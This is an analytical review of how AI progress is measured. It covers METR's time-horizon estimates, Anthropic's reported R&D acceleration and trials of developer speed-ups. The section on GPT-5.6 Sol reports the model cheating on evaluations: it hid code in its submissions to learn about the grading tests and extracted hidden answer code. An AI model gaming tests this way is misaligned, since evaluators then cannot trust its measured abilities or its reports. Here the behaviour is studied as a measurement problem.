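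METR's fitting procedure had also made the curves too flat by penalising steep slopes, a technique called regularisation. METR corrected this mistake on 3 March 2026. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. When METR then tried other reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that giving each model its own slope mostly adds noise.

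A few tasks can change the estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve can. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and accounts for it in its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

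### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. It put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval can start well below 16 hours because that figure marks where the suite stops giving useful measurements, not a statistical lower limit.

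To call Mythos Preview a jump, we need to know what the earlier trend would have produced. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before it. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, two months of ordinary progress would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 17. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that Mythos Preview represents over eight months of progress in two, and eight months at that rate would give about 43 hours. Both figures are inside the interval.

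Two and eight months of progress are somewhat easier to tell apart if the trend is faster. If horizons double every 89 days, which is METR's estimate for the period since 2024, two months of progress would give a horizon of 19 hours and eight months would give 80 hours, which is outside Mythos Preview's interval. But both figures assume that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and its interval is even wider than Mythos Preview's.

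Comparing two such intervals exaggerates the uncertainty in one respect, because both models attempted the same tasks and a selection that happened to suit AI would raise both horizons. A task-by-task comparison might show quite convincingly that Mythos Preview is the better model. It could not show how many hours longer its horizon is, because that would require tasks long enough for the model to fail most of them. The horizon data therefore neither establish a jump nor rule one out.

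One way around the ceiling is to demand more reliability. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview exhausts the suite only because METR sets the bar at 50%, and that there is plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at about four hours, and the suite has many more tasks on either side of that length. This makes the 80% horizon a better place to look for a jump. However, it was more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the choice of curve for Opus 4.6, and METR thinks that errors in the task lengths bias it downwards. Marcus also notes that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more than software.

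### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into a different problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

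METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance of success being estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Completing the task by the rules while free to cheat |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Completing the task on an attempt without cheating |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Passing by any means |

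Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, of which four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. Each percentage correctly measures a different quantity, so more data would not make them converge.

A safety evaluator may instead want to know how often the model would succeed if it could not cheat. Without cheating, the four cheating attempts might all have failed or all succeeded, so the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Discarding the four attempts gives the right answer only if the model was as likely to cheat on attempts it would otherwise have passed as on those it would have failed. If it cheats mainly when stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. For Sol, discarding cheating attempts also removed all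 the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit exceeds 11,000 hours.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older. That could mean that progress has stalled, or that Sol is more capable but also more likely to cheat. If cheating becomes more common from one generation of models to the next, METR's usual rule will understate the growth in what models can do without cheating. The cheating rate also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so even comparisons under the same rule can be misleading.

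METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, "Critical". This is a sensible way to reach a safety decision with poor data, but because the judgement assumes the trend continued, it can't also be evidence that Sol was on the trend.

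### How long the long tasks really are

The task lengths themselves are uncertain too. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. METR compared repeated timings with each other and estimates with later timings. It found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

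Errors of this size bias the top of the scale upwards, because the tasks that METR lists as longest are disproportionately those whose length it has overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been lucky as well as good. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for more hours than it should. To estimate this effect, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on the exact figures. A cruder check, capping all lengths at eight hours, reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

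Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if slower or less able people give up, a task will seem easier than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised model horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

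The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis because METR's trend line uses the logarithm of the horizon. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would be halved and the time between doublings would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are relative to short ones. The available data could not test this. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers were a small and biased sample. That bias may make the horizons wrong by a large factor, but it affects the trend only if it differs between short and long tasks.

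### Doubling times from different starting dates

METR's estimate of the pace depends on the start date of the data and on which tasks are in the suite. The old suite had 170 tasks, and the new one keeps most of them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
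| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first figure for the new suite uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

Extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon for a year gives about 44 hours with the trend from the longest record and more than 200 with the trend from the shortest. Compared with the full record, the pace since 2024 is 1.8 times as fast on the old suite and 2.2 times as fast on the new one, so a rule that requires the pace to double would be met only on the new suite.

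Adding new tasks steepened the trend by lowering the estimated horizons of old models and raising those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. On the old suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, doubling about every six months. On the new suite, the horizon for the same two models grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, doubling about every five months. METR concludes that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

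These doubling times date from January 2026, before the March correction. A 20% cut to the newest models' estimates is about a third of a doubling, so the correction probably lengthens the 89-day doubling time by a few days at most. Statistical uncertainty is a bigger concern. For models since 2023, the 95% interval on the new suite is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the shorter record since 2024.

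### Whether the steeper trend is real

The pace since 2024 is faster than the long-run pace on both suites, so the choice of tasks seems to affect how large the speed-up is more than whether there is one. Epoch AI compared several curves and also found that time horizons had accelerated. However, the suites share most of their tasks, and a skill that companies began to train for in 2024 would raise scores on both.

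In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

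According to Lee, the time horizon of the leading models rose from four minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024. They therefore crossed this easy stretch as the trend began to steepen, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from using task length as the scale. The same finding makes later progress look more impressive, because horizons have kept doubling quickly on tasks that do get harder as they get longer.

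Researchers who agree that the newest measurements are poor draw different conclusions from them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the leading model's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The following month, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take that estimate literally but says her forecasts already feel much too conservative. Lee thinks the data can't show whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. Lee's caution seems right for the few months around Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because measurement error could produce or hide several months of progress. The evidence for a faster pace since 2024 is stronger because it comes from many models with horizons well below the ceiling.

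Even a real acceleration on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be graded by a computer, may not extend to ordinary work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

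Part of that gap depends on which humans are used for comparison, because an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This slower growth is better evidence than the gap against a rapid trend in real work, though staff may give better models harder requests of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

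METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure stronger models by adding tasks with much longer estimated human times and others that are more open-ended. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If the lengths of the longer tasks are estimates, the top of the scale will still depend on guesses about how long people would take.

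## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 and its cause

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records. It concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably explains most of the speed-up. Benchmark scores give a rough measure of the pace, but METR's figure for AI's contribution is a judgement based largely on material Anthropic did not let it publish.

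### What METR could see and publish

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute (the computing power used to train models) and on how efficient its training methods had become, staff numbers, code statistics and internal surveys. METR also describes about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics but left out particularly sensitive ones (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research also collected data and did some of the analysis. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

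Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redactions included estimates of how much training had accelerated, the breakdown of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster.

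METR warned that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. But full publication might not have settled the matter. METR writes in its introduction, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

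### The estimate of 1.9

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones because it knew when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it did in the previous two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

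A doubling is well inside the interval. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution, with a longer tail on the high side, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. However, the interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not uncertainty about the choice of models, the date of the break or the shape of the scale.

The scale is the largest problem for this estimate. As with the 2024 speed-up, the result depends on whether every point represents the same improvement, which here depends on the assumed spread of difficulty among the tasks. Brinsa reports that METR's estimated ratio of the new pace to the old ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well. The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.1 if each recent point represents a little under 60% as much improvement as an earlier one, and rises to 2.9 if it represents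 about 50% more. More testing of the same models would shrink the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it wouldn't reveal which assumption is right. The scores therefore suggest that the pace rose, but they don't determine where between 1.1 and 2.9 the ratio lies.

The choice of models seems to matter less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, gave a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

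METR's headline figure, "around twice", is a broader judgement than the 1.9. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it draws on the redacted evidence as well as the scores. METR would not be surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree. METR says the figure could exaggerate the speed-up, because the AECI favours tasks with easily checked results and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

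Outsiders can't yet check the figure against everyday work. Naam found that progress on OpenAI's internal tasks was much slower than benchmarks implied, but notes that Anthropic has not released data of comparable detail and quality.

### A jump, a faster pace or both

Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi was always sceptical of this reading but considers it valid given the public data. An increase in model size could plausibly have caused the jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, inferred from the model's roughly fivefold higher price that it might be about five times as large. If so, Anthropic would have brought forward gains it would otherwise have made later, and it could not have kept up that rate of increase.

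The unreleased models make a pure jump much less plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. If there had been a pure jump, all three would lie above the old trend by the same amount as Mythos Preview. On the chart, the gap appears to keep widening, which indicates a steeper slope.

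The data are still consistent with a jump as well as a steeper slope. dprkay, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to make the charts, fitted a trend with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These are informal fits to a small number of models, and dprkay concedes that the whole pattern may be noise. They show how Anthropic could have made two years of progress in one year without doubling its pace, because part of the gain would have come from a one-time jump.

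Drawing a single trend through Anthropic's models is complicated because models of different sizes have improved at different rates. Without the Mythos models, which are Anthropic's largest, dprkay gets a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one slope has to change. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain part of the difference. If so, the smaller models are catching up with Mythos, and that part of their recent pace is temporary. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

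### Ruling out training compute

Anthropic uses far more computing power than it used to, but its use was already growing before October 2025, so that growth is part of the old trend. If training compute tripled every year and each tripling added eight points to the score, compute would add eight points a year both before and after the break, and would explain none of the difference. Compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had started to grow faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

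This is METR's firmest claim about causes, but it concerns only the trend, so compute could still explain differences between individual models. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were well below it. Mythos Preview would then look like a jump compared with them even if compute had grown steadily overall.

### How METR arrived at 80%

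With compute excluded, the remaining possible causes include hiring, new data, research breakthroughs and AI itself. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. Improvements tend to become harder to find, so without faster growth in compute, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up. Anthropic's use of AI did increase remarkably. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of R&D work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. The share of the work done by AI need not match how much faster the work goes.

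METR judges that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Rodriguez summarizes the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none can explain why it has lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the detailed argument.

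The public part of the argument is stronger against a single event than against a continuing change such as hiring, which can go on for years. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers at Anthropic is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another favours an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except for a label identifying it as a non-AI factor. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

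If other causes steepened the trend in late 2025 and AI sustains it now, the timing also requires a coincidence. AI's contribution must have grown at about the rate at which the other causes faded, or the slope should have changed again. A second steepening during 2026, which dprkay suspects, would remove the need for this coincidence, but the scores are too noisy to confirm one.

The interviews support a plausible explanation of how AI could have sped up progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with some early signs of autonomous contributions. These accounts can't establish a percentage, and METR presents the 80% as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty.

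Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much AI sped up their own work. The average for the most capable internal model in October was about 12 times. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. The employees also had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

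Less subjective estimates are smaller, but they need strong assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. All these figures describe people's work, so they can show that AI contributes enough to matter, but not what share of the company's acceleration it caused.

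### A later start on reinforcement learning

A rival explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, and the recent speed-up is mostly the delayed benefit. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If Anthropic also took longer to devote large amounts of computing power to this kind of training, its progress would have sped up later than the industry's. METR's baseline would then include many slow months, and the ratio of 1.9 would partly reflect a scale-up in reinforcement learning that other companies had already been through.

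*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar argument about the whole industry. It attributes the steeper time-horizon trend to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Once the two are similar in size, reinforcement learning can't keep growing so much faster than the two combined. The lasting effect would be a one-time shift that brings the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

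Such a shift could happen without any change in the growth of total training compute. Suppose the total triples every year, and within 18 months a company raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 260-fold over that period, but only threefold a year afterward if the share stays at 50%. The company could improve unusually fast for a year or two, so ruling out faster growth in total compute does not rule out the rival account. However, METR also had compute figures for the separate kinds of training, which would have revealed such a shift, and it still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. Nobody else can repeat this check because Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress.

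The public evidence is mixed. METR lists an unusually slow period before October 2025 as a possible source of error. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research when it released the model, as Forecasting AI Futures notes, but did not give details. Epoch AI's index of the best public models showed no clear second acceleration up to September 2026, which is consistent with Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

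But by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record on that index, so Anthropic was no longer behind the best public models when it trained Models 2, 3 and 4. It could still have been finishing its own expansion of reinforcement learning, though dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute is already very high and may be impossible to double again. Anthropic's earlier pace may not have been slow, either. Its 15 points a year before October 2025 matched the industry's pace after the 2024 speed-up, if AECI points are about the same size as Epoch AI's. But the two indices may use different scales, which would make this comparison worthless.

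Several kinds of evidence could separate the accounts:

- **Pretraining on its own.** A late start on reinforcement learning would not make pretraining improve faster, whereas AI assistance should. dprkay guesses that algorithmic progress in pretraining takes three to six months to show up, so the effect might be delayed. OpenAI recently published a record of how its pretraining has improved, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same, as thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports.
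- **Dated spending.** Figures for how much compute Anthropic and OpenAI devoted to reinforcement learning each quarter would show whether Anthropic was late, and whether its scores rose when the spending did.
- **OpenAI's internal models.** OpenAI also uses AI heavily in research but began reinforcement learning earlier. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's pace should also have risen in 2026.
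- **The next year or so.** A temporary boost should fade once reinforcement learning stops growing faster than total compute. If the pace stays at twice the old one long after that, the rival account will be hard to maintain.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double, which its policy defines as making as much progress in one year as "one would see in two years at baseline". The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Zinner explains that Anthropic uses two baselines, the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. Besides the test of cause, the policy requires that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

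The result can depend on the choice of historical baseline. For example, a company's score might rise by 8, 13 and 17 points in three successive years, then by 30 in the fourth.

| Baseline | Points a year | Fourth year's pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first three years | 12.7 | 2.4 |
| Average of the second and third years | 15 | 2.0 |
| Third year only | 17 | 1.8 |

Using the fastest earlier period for comparison keeps a slow start from making ordinary progress look like a doubling. But that period must also be free of significant AI contributions. If AI was already helping noticeably in the third year, that year doesn't qualify. The fastest remaining year is then the second, with 13 points, and the ratio rises to 2.3.

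The estimated pace without AI also depends on how much of the increase is attributed to AI. If METR's ratio of 1.9 and its 80% share are accurate, and the share refers to the increase in pace, then the increase is 0.9 times the old pace and AI contributes 0.72 of that 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, so its actual pace is only about 1.6 times what it would have been. For AI to have doubled the pace Anthropic would have had without it, while causing 80% of the increase, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace. If AI already contributed to the old pace, the ratio would be somewhat higher than 1.6 and the total needed somewhat lower than 2.7.

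By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's progress is slightly less than twice as fast as it was in the past, and further below twice as fast as it would be today without AI. The uncertainty is large enough that both ratios could be above two. Even so, current observations alone do not make a strong case that Anthropic has met the threshold, and Anthropic did not rely on them alone.

### From a staff survey to the November determination

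In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. In May, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

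METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had become available since the model's release. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before full automation, and this objection turned out to be more important than the survey's flaws. METR asked for better surveys and for indicators that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had other internal evidence, including research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but that the report only summarised it.

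Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered February to July. By then Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so they could no longer show how far the models were from automating research. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but considered its models a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

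The unredacted version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because with this much uncertainty an estimate of 1.97 gives almost no information about which side of the threshold the true value is on. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

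Anthropic's position then changed quickly as it prepared to go public. In its 26 October prospectus, the company warned that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than it could develop matching safety measures, as Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports. Anthropic also warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

On 2 November, Anthropic added that in the past it had recognised such an acceleration only after it happened, and the amended prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from the assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

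On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The amendment also removed an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

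Relying on expectations lets Anthropic decide without waiting for benchmark trends to catch up, but makes the decision harder to check. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of the redactions. METR itself found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which gives the determination some support. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in that finding.

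Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity, using AI to look for threats from both employees and AI systems, and conducting ambitious security research. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

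## How much AI speeds up software developers

AI research involves a lot of programming, so AI could speed up its own development by making programmers faster. Capability scores like Anthropic's also reflect hiring and growth in computing power, so this effect is easier to isolate by comparing programming work done with and without AI. The measured speedup then has to be converted into a rate of AI progress. Todd estimates that making AI researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs compute.

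Published estimates range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much coding activity. Much of this spread is because the studies measure different things and coding tools changed greatly between early 2025 and 2026.

### A coin flip for every task

Earlier trials usually gave programmers an assigned task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that three AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. AI may help more or less with a single assigned task than with ordinary work, so Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked developers to bring their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

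METR ran this trial with 16 developers, who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects they were working on. They listed real bug reports and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed, mostly using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The estimand was the percentage change in completion time:

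S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI allowed, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly longer, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and those done without it serve as the control group. Developers defined each task before it was assigned, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

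The result applies to these developers, the tasks they submitted and the tools of early 2025. It measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the screen recordings the researchers labelled, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Tasks were assigned at random, but the 16 developers were volunteers and may not represent programmers in general. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the slowdown was partly due to the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. They consider their results compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

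Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. None of them had done the same task both with and without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively. These errors are a good reason to distrust staff polls about AI speed-ups, including those at Anthropic.

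### When developers withhold tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Partly because of conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses stronger wording, saying the data suggest a "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the results better, since both intervals include zero.

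The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers less willing to work under this restriction.

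To see how this affects the estimate, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI reduces 40 of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other 60. The developer withholds some of the 40, and a coin flip assigns the rest as before.

| Tasks withheld | Tasks submitted | Average time with AI | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.8 hours | 30% |
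| 10 | 90 | 3.0 hours | 25% |
| 20 | 80 | 3.25 hours | 19% |
| 30 | 70 | 3.6 hours | 11% |
| 40 | 60 | 4.0 hours | 0% |

Every row gives the correct effect for the submitted tasks. The selection bias comes from treating that as the effect on all the developer's work. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial gives a lower bound on the overall benefit but no upper bound, because the bottom row would be the same even if AI finished each of the 40 missing tasks in one minute.

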